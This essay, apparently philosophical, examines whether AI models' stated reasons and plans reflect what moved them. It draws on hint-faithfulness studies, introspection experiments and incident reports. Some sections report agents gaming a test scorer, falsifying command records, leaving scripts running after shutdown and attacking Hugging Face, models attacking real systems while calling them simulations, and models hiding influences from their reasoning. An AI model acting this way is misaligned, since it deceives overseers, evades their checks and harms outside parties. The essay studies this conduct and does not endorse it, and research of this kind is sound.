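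Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, replies that this reading confuses two questions. Suppose Joan picks the right-most pair of stockings and says that it is the smoothest. For Sandis, her reason is what she took into account, that this pair is smoother. That is false, but people often act on false beliefs. The position of the stockings may explain why she *thought* they were smoother. So "The reason for her choice was their position" may be true, but "Her reason for choosing them was their position" is not. Sandis compares this to a cow that dies of BSE, where the disease is the reason for the cow's death but not the cow's reason for dying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that researchers looked for the causes of people's decision-making when they should have asked about the decision-making itself.

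This is close to the grammatical view, which holds that a person who gives a reason is not reporting a cause she has discovered. She can still be insincere or act in ways that contradict the reason she gives.

Sandis is right that the position of the stockings does not compete with their smoothness as Joan's reason. But he also says the evidence confirms that features such as position influence people by changing what they believe about their reasons. The stocking study does not show this, because the interviewer asked for reasons only after people had chosen. Joan might have picked the last pair for no reason and noticed how smooth it was only when she was asked for one.

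Sandis himself proposes a test. A stated reason makes no difference to what a person does if she would have acted the same way whatever she took her reason to be. Suppose we told Joan that all four pairs were identical. Her explanation would be supported if she said that any of them would do, but not if she still insisted on the right-most pair and praised its colour instead. Sandis accepts that some people fail the test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about harmless violations of taboos such as the one against incest, and they gave up one argument after another without changing their verdict. Sandis also accepts that people who explain choosing a swapped photograph are making up a reason, since they are trying to justify a choice they never made.

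Davidson could agree with nearly all of this, since the position of the stockings may have caused the belief that caused Joan's choice. The experiments therefore do not show whether the causal account or the grammatical view is correct. On either view, Joan may sincerely give a reason that was not hers, and we can test her answer by asking what she would have done if she had not believed the stockings were smoother.

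### Planted hints

Research on the "faithfulness" of a chain of thought examines whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the usual method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models questions with a hint favouring a particular answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical hints, including a statement that a Stanford professor "really thinks that the answer is C", computer code that marks C as correct, and a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

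Suppose a model is asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, and correctly chooses carbon dioxide. A researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks it is argon. Now the model chooses argon, and writes that the lighter gases escaped into space and left the heavy argon behind. It does not mention the professor. *CRoS* (2026) counts such cases using only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and hints that suggest a wrong answer:

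acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

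Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, with 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs in total. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are not typical of all models. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

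The rates also depend on the method of classification. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone, some of the methods agreed with one another hardly more often than they would by chance. Such differences may arise partly from different definitions of an acknowledgement. The study of steering vectors used another model as a judge and instructed it to look for "any reference to a professor", which would include a reference that dismissed the professor's opinion. *CRoS* counts only chains that acknowledge the hint's influence.

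Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. But they may leave it out because answers are shorter than the working. In another study he cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. People are selective in a similar way, since someone who gets useful advice and then sees for herself that it is right may explain why it is right without mentioning the advice.

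### What an unmentioned hint shows

In these studies, researchers change the circumstances and watch what the model does. Tom's sister used the same method when she asked whether he would have visited their aunt if the will had already been signed. Defenders of the grammatical view can accept such tests, because they have always allowed that conduct can contradict what someone says about himself. Causalists can also accept them, as evidence of what caused the answer.

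A professor's opinion, unlike the position of stockings on a table, is a good reason for giving an answer. If the model chose argon because it took the professor's word for it, the argument about escaping gases was not its reason. But the professor's opinion might instead have led the model to find that argument convincing. Sandis describes a Professor Moody who believes he marks essays purely on merit, although his mood affects what he sees in them. A reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian on a bad day and imaginative on a good one. His bad mood explains why he finds fault with an essay, but the faults are his reasons for the low mark. If the model was like Moody, the argument about escaping gases was its reason, though its chain of thought left out why it found the argument convincing.

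To tell these possibilities apart, we could keep the mention of the professor but challenge the argument, for instance by telling the model that argon did not build up on Mars in this way. If the model went back to carbon dioxide, the argument had affected its answer. If it stuck to argon and gave a new argument, as Haidt's subjects did, the first argument had not. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test on earlier Claude models by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

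A hint study on its own therefore shows that an answer depended on something the model did not mention, so reading a model's written reasoning cannot be relied on to reveal everything that influenced it. The study does not show that the reasons the model did mention were not its reasons.

### Correct explanations that give no reason

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used the same method without planting hints. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the output range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one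 of 30 responses.

If someone asked Gemma why it gave the wrong range, "The names misled me" would be a correct answer, but it would not give Gemma's reason for saying "2 to 9". Someone who believes that the range is 2 to 9 cannot support that belief by saying that the names misled them. If Gemma had a reason, it was presumably something like "the maximum is 10". So a correct explanation of an answer need not be a reason for it, just as Joan's reason can be false and still be hers.

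Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The training improved predictions on new kinds of case, including whether a model would have answered differently without a planted hint. They do not claim that the models learned to introspect. A model could become very good at such predictions and still know itself only as a careful observer would, like the speaker Wittgenstein imagined, who works out what he believes by listening to his own words.

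They also tested whether examining a model's activations helps predict the effect of changes to the prompt. Three tools that had helped uncover behaviour deliberately trained into models gave no improvement over reading the transcript. The result suggests that, for now, experiments on a model's behaviour are a better guide to what would change its answer than reading its activations. It does not show that inner workings are irrelevant, because the predictors could only read the activations, not alter them.

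### How Claude adds

Many researchers define the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by what happens inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as how far the steps in the text correspond to the model's actual reasoning mechanisms. Because these mechanisms are hard to interpret, researchers usually test faithfulness by looking for inconsistent behaviour, such as giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers and supporting it with different arguments.

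The 2025 study that traced how Claude writes rhyming couplets directly compared a model's explanation with its mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

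Defenders of the grammatical view can deny that this mismatch shows Claude misstated its reason. People cannot describe what their neurons do when they add 36 and 59 either, and nobody concludes that they are wrong about how they do sums. They give the calculation that supports the answer, as Wittgenstein's pupil did when she explained 391 by her multiplication. If Claude was being asked what makes 95 the right answer, its reply was correct.

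But "How did you work it out?" can also be a question about what someone did. If a pupil remembered 95 from yesterday's test but says she carried the one, she is not telling the truth. People carry the one on paper or in their heads, and a teacher can interrupt them halfway and ask what they have so far. Claude had not written down any such step before it answered.

Different methods also lead to different mistakes. Someone who adds two-digit numbers and forgets to carry gets a total that is ten too low, in this case 85. A system that combines the correct last digit with a poor estimate could just as easily get 105. The pattern of Claude's mistakes could therefore count against its claim to have carried the one, as with Clever Hans, even if nobody examined its activations. The circuit study gives good grounds for rejecting Claude's explanation as an account of what it did, but it does not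 show that Claude had some other reason for answering 95.

### Planted thoughts

Other researchers have tested whether models can report anything about their inner workings. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers recorded the activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed a planted thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

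In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took this further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They call the states built from a few of these directions the J-space. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the model said "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

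They then compared the part of a concept's representation that lies in the J-space with the rest. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was swapped.

Gurnee and colleagues also inserted concepts into Claude's processing. When they inserted the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it reported lightning only when it came to name the thought. Such reports were correct in most trials. But the researchers had begun Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and when they inserted nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant". The experiment shows that Claude can name an inserted concept, which is easier than telling whether there is one.

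These results fit the account of avowals at least as well as they fit the Cartesian picture, in which Claude observes an item inside itself. The researchers identified the J-space by its tendency to produce words, and the results can be explained without a further process that inspects it. A person who says "I was thinking of football" does not normally inspect anything either. The results also show that something settles Claude's answer just before it names a sport, which need not be true in the game of twenty questions.

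A concept can be active in a model without being a reason for its answer. If "professor" were active in the J-space when the model chose argon, the model might still not have relied on the professor. To find out, researchers would have to remove the concept and see whether the answer changed, as they do when they remove a hint from the prompt.

The J-space may help to explain why models leave hints out. Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-space until the researchers asked Claude to name the part of speech. A hint might likewise influence an answer without the model being able to report it, just as the position of the stockings influenced Joan without her being able to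 report it. Or the model might be able to mention the hint but not do so. Only the second case resembles insincerity, and the acknowledgement rate does not distinguish between the two.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a connection between what a model would say if asked and what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct improved even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the concepts instilled by the training largely undid the improvement. Queloz held that a person's reason depends partly on what he would say if asked. The experiment shows that what a language model would say if asked can be linked to its conduct, though here the researchers had trained the model to produce the answers, and the principles were general.

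### Announced plans

AI agents often say what they are going to do, for example, "I'll check the backups and then delete the old volume." In Anscombe's terms, this could be a prediction or an expression of intention. A prediction would rest on evidence, perhaps that agents like this one usually check backups first. If the sentence expresses an intention, the agent should be able to say what the check is for.

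An agent's statement that it will check the backups before deleting a volume works as a prediction if the agent does what it says often enough. For the statement to express an intention, the agent's later conduct must also show that it treats the plan as something to carry out. If it deletes the volume without checking, corrects its report to "backups not checked" and carries on, it has treated its plan as the detective in Anscombe's shop treats his list, as a record to correct when it doesn't match what happened. If it notices before the deletion that it has skipped the check, and goes back to do it, it has treated its conduct as the mistake. An agent with an intention may also change its mind for a reason, such as learning that another agent has just tested the backups. An apology is weak evidence either way, because a model can write one whether or not it ever had the plan.

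The plan must do more than help to cause the agent's conduct, because a prediction can do that too. A nervous waiter may drop the tray because he hears someone say that he will. Similarly, the sentence about checking backups becomes part of the agent's input and may make it more likely to check them. The conduct must also follow the plan in detail, so that if the plan had mentioned only yesterday's backup, the agent would have checked only that one. Finally, the conduct must respond to the plan's purpose. If the first backup turns out to be unreadable, an agent that is checking to avoid losing data will not delete the volume just because it has done the check.

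There is little direct evidence about this. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how three models handled sources they were supposed to represent faithfully. When a model's chain of thought argued for following the source, the output almost always followed it. Claude's chain of thought usually argued that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. Claude failed at the task, but it still did what it had said there was reason to do. In both cases the model's words matched its conduct, but they would also match if they were only a good prediction. The output also came straight after the reasoning, so there was no time for an obstacle to arise. To test for intention, an experimenter could make the backups unavailable after the agent has announced its plan, and see whether it looks for another way to check them or goes straight on to the deletion.

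## How to judge what an AI agent intended

An experimenter can take away an agent's backups and watch what it does next. People who investigate an accident usually arrive too late for that, and have to work out from the records what the agent was trying to do. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators who had spent six days at OpenAI judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

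The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and within hours had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag without using the weakness. OpenAI had not included such a check, but because the agents believed it existed, they wanted a way to make a cheat look legitimate, and details of the scorer would help.

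### The evidence for a motive

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought. They told AI systems to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
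| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

If the tags are right, at least 86 of the agents expressed both of the most common motives. The AI analysts also picked one primary motive for each agent. They chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent.

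The agents' conduct supports the same conclusion. They already had the flags, so they had no need to steal them, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Before the attack, most of the activity on their message board was about fooling the scorer. For example, some agents set up scripts that would run after they had submitted their work and shut down, and would send the other agents information about the scorer. They risked failing their own tasks by doing this, and they would never see the results. Others practised falsifying the record of their commands. An agent that only wanted the answer to its own task would have had little reason to do any of this.

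What the agents left alone is harder to interpret. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. That is how an agent with this purpose would behave, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of budget.

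METR stated its judgement cautiously. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail, and the AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also could not question the other model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

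A chain of thought can also leave out what influenced an agent, as the studies of planted hints found. But there is some reason to trust what the agents wrote in this case. They planned their cheating openly, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had doctored it.

### Two readings of the same search

METR considered the alternative explanation that the agents were looking for solutions, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that wants the records of earlier attempts may hope to copy a solution or to see how the scorer treated other agents. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote, "Could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", and added that even failed attempts might contain something new, which fits either motive. Many agents had no clear idea of how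 the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

OpenAI's own report differs in emphasis, describing the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tasks and saying that agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions. The difference partly disappears if we arrange the descriptions in a series, as Anscombe did with the man at the pump. An agent searches private data to learn about the scorer, and it wants to learn about the scorer in order to pass the test. METR describes the nearer aim, and OpenAI describes a more distant one.

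But solving a task is different from getting the scorer to pass it. On Anscombe's account, nobody can act to bring about a result he accepts will not happen, so an agent that had concluded its task was impossible was not looking for a solution, though it could still be looking for a pass. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. METR's description is better for such agents, while OpenAI's may be right about agents that still hoped to find a solution.

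In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says only that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining the attack. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that the attack as a whole had a main motive, because it does not require 700 agents to have shared an intention.

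### What would overturn the judgement

Suppose an agent opened a folder that contained both a worked solution to its task and the scorer's code, and said it had come for the scorer. Defenders of the grammatical view would judge that statement by what the agent did next. They would reject it if the agent copied and submitted the solution and ignored the code. If the agent studied the code and told the others what it had learned, they would accept the statement without needing to know anything about the agent's activations. They could still withdraw that acceptance after some discoveries about how the agent worked, such as that a script had inserted the sentences about the scorer into every transcript.

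A causalist would be less satisfied with the tags. The 86 or more agents that expressed both motives are like Tom, who had two reasons for visiting his aunt. The reason an agent wrote about most may not be the one that moved it. A causalist would want to test this by restarting the agent from just before it joined the attack, with every mention of the scorer removed from what it had read, to see whether it still joined. If most agents still joined, that would cast doubt on the judgement. Nobody could run this test on the main model after OpenAI deactivated it.

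Someone who thinks intentions are inner states would treat METR's judgement as a reasonable guess that still needs to be confirmed. Researchers could confirm it by finding a pattern in the agent's activations that represented the aim and guided the search, so that altering the pattern made the agent look for solutions instead of code. To recognise such a pattern, they would still have to start from agents whose aims were clear from their behaviour.

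An interpretationist looks for the attribution that makes better sense of everything the agents did. The wish to understand the scorer explains the scripts and the falsified records, but the wish for answers does not. However, an agent that joined late, took on a job assigned by another agent and stopped an hour later may have done nothing that favours either attribution. An interpretationist can say there is no further fact about which motive was primary in such a case. If so, the division into 60 and 30 per cent is more precise than the facts allow.

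### A retracted claim about what Claude believed

Anthropic ran the kind of test that METR could not. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude regularly stated in its chain of thought. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

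The researchers edited the evidence Claude Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from various points in its transcript. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

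Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its assumption about permission therefore clearly affected its conduct, whereas Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had little effect.

It is more reasonable to conclude that the supposed simulation was not Mythos 5's main reason for carrying on than that the model was lying. People who want to go on with something often persuade themselves that it is harmless, and the model did stop when the evidence left no room for doubt. Anthropic learned more from the reruns than from examining the model's activations, which gave only weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

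They also showed that a single run may prove little. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when the researchers restarted it, it continued attacking in most runs. Taken alone, the first run looks like good evidence that the model never meant to harm anyone.

### A definition that can be tested

The idea behind these reruns can be turned into a definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) says that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

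In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose that the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he does not care about the car. His only alternative is to do nothing. The first row of the table gives the value of each choice as things stand, and each of the other rows gives the values if one outcome were guaranteed whatever Bob did.

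| | Bob starts the fire | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| The insurer pays anyway | 6 | 10 |
| Alice's car is destroyed anyway | 6 | 0 |
| The garage burns down anyway | 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

If the insurer pays anyway, doing nothing is at least as good for Bob as starting the fire, so he intends the payout. If the car is destroyed anyway, he still does better by starting the fire, so its destruction is a foreseen side effect. This holds even if he regrets losing the car, say at a cost of 1, because starting the fire would give him 5 and doing nothing would give him −1. The last row shows that he intends the garage to burn, though not for its own sake, because if lightning set it on fire, he would get his payout without doing anything.

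Anscombe would agree on all three outcomes. Asked why he is burning the garage, Bob can answer "to get the insurance", but he cannot say that he is destroying the car in order to do anything. The test also fits her view that the ordinary workman does not intend to poison the household. He wants his wages, and he would still have to pump to earn them if the household were going to die of poison anyway. Both accounts count a necessary means as intended, so for Ward and colleagues, a robot that has to resist being switched off to fetch coffee intends to resist.

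The definition also allows a set of outcomes to be intended together, since an agent can have several reasons for acting. Suppose Bob hates Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 8 to him. Starting the fire is now worth 14. Doing nothing would be worth only 10 if the payout were guaranteed, and only 8 if the loss of the car were, but it would be worth 18 if both were guaranteed. Because only guaranteeing both makes doing nothing worth more than starting the fire, Bob intends both. A further condition excludes results that come about by chance. If a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield, and a submarine that never received them wanders in, the spy did not intentionally cause it to enter.

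### Where the definition and the people part

The definition is useful because it applies even to agents that cannot say why they act, such as Anscombe's cat. It replaces her question "Why?" with a question about what the agent would choose. But applying it requires someone to list the possible outcomes and say how much the agent values each, and nobody can observe these values directly in a person or a language model.

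The definition also assumes that an agent acts on everything it values. Suppose a place in the will is worth 10 to Tom, cheering up his aunt is worth 3, and the drive is worth −1, so visiting is worth 12. Staying at home is worth 10 if his place in the will is guaranteed, 3 if someone else is certain to cheer up his aunt, and 13 if both are guaranteed. Staying is better than visiting only if both are guaranteed, so the definition implies that he intends to cheer her up as well as to get the money. But in the story as first told, he goes only because of the will. A defender could reply that someone who ignores one of his own reasons is not choosing in the way the definition describes. That is true, but it means we cannot use the definition to identify which reason such a person acted on.

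Deviant causal chains also remain a problem. Ward and colleagues consider Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They say that Louis did not intend this death, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. That explanation does not apply to Davidson's climber, who knows whose weight is on the rope. If we treat loosening his grip as his choice, the definition implies that he intended to be rid of the weight. To avoid this result, we must already know that he did not choose to let go, and the definition gives us no way to find that out.

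Observers who can see only an agent's behaviour can use a second version of the definition, in which they change the agent's circumstances and see whether it adapts. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose optimally however its circumstances changed, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents often don't meet these conditions. For example, OpenAI called its internal research model "highly persistent", and a persistent agent may keep searching for something it already has.

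METR's argument already applies this test in part. The agents had the flags without attacking Hugging Face and attacked anyway, so they did not do it for the flags. But they did not have worked solutions, so the rival reading is still possible. An experimenter could give one group of agents a full description of the scorer and another group worked solutions, then count how many in each group still joined an attack in a simulated setting. If only the group with the scorer description lost interest in attacking, METR's judgement would be much stronger. If both groups carried on, they might have had another aim, such as helping the other agents, or might simply have been persistent.

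### Lies and chimpanzees

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test whether a detector can catch models deceiving people. Such a test requires examples that are known to be deceptive or honest. Calling a false statement a lie implies that the speaker believed it was false and meant to mislead someone. Both are hard to establish for a language model, which may be repeating an error from its training or playing a part.

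The best reply is that some cases are much clearer than others. The agents in ExploitGym discussed how to make cheating look legitimate, then built and tested ways to do it, because they expected the scorer to check. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans. A pattern that depends so closely on the expected audience is better evidence of an intention to mislead than any single false sentence. The check did not exist, but an agent can still try to deceive a checker it wrongly believes is there. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a detector that works on such blatant cases may miss the subtle ones, where researchers need it most.

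Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object to how researchers study "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not want. They compare this work with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In both fields, they argue, researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who had learned signs, seemed to form sentences until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied films of him and found that he was largely following his teachers' prompts.

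Some of this criticism applies to METR's investigation. The transcripts contain memorable outbursts, such as "OH MY GOD!" when an agent found the message board, and Sol's sympathy with the agents it was studying resembles some trainers' affection for their apes. The investigators relied less on anecdote by searching all the transcripts they had, but they had no control group. Anthropic's reruns are closer to what the critics ask for, because the researchers changed one part of the evidence at a time.

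But Nim wanted an orange when he signed for one, whether or not he had produced a sentence, so Terrace's findings did not show that he had no aims. Likewise, we can say that an agent was trying to find out how a scorer worked without calling the agent a schemer. That claim needs less evidence than a claim of scheming, and the agents' messages and experiments provide a good deal of evidence for it.

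Courts also infer intentions from conduct. Ward and colleagues' definition matches what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only what the defendant wanted as an end or a means. Indirect intent is wider. It also includes side effects that are almost certain to follow, so it would cover the destruction of Alice's car. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose holding AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and making the people and companies that design and use them responsible for the harm. A court could then ask whether OpenAI had taken enough care with its test, without deciding what the agents wanted. The engineers who redesign the test would still need to know what the agents wanted, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents whose target was the scorer.
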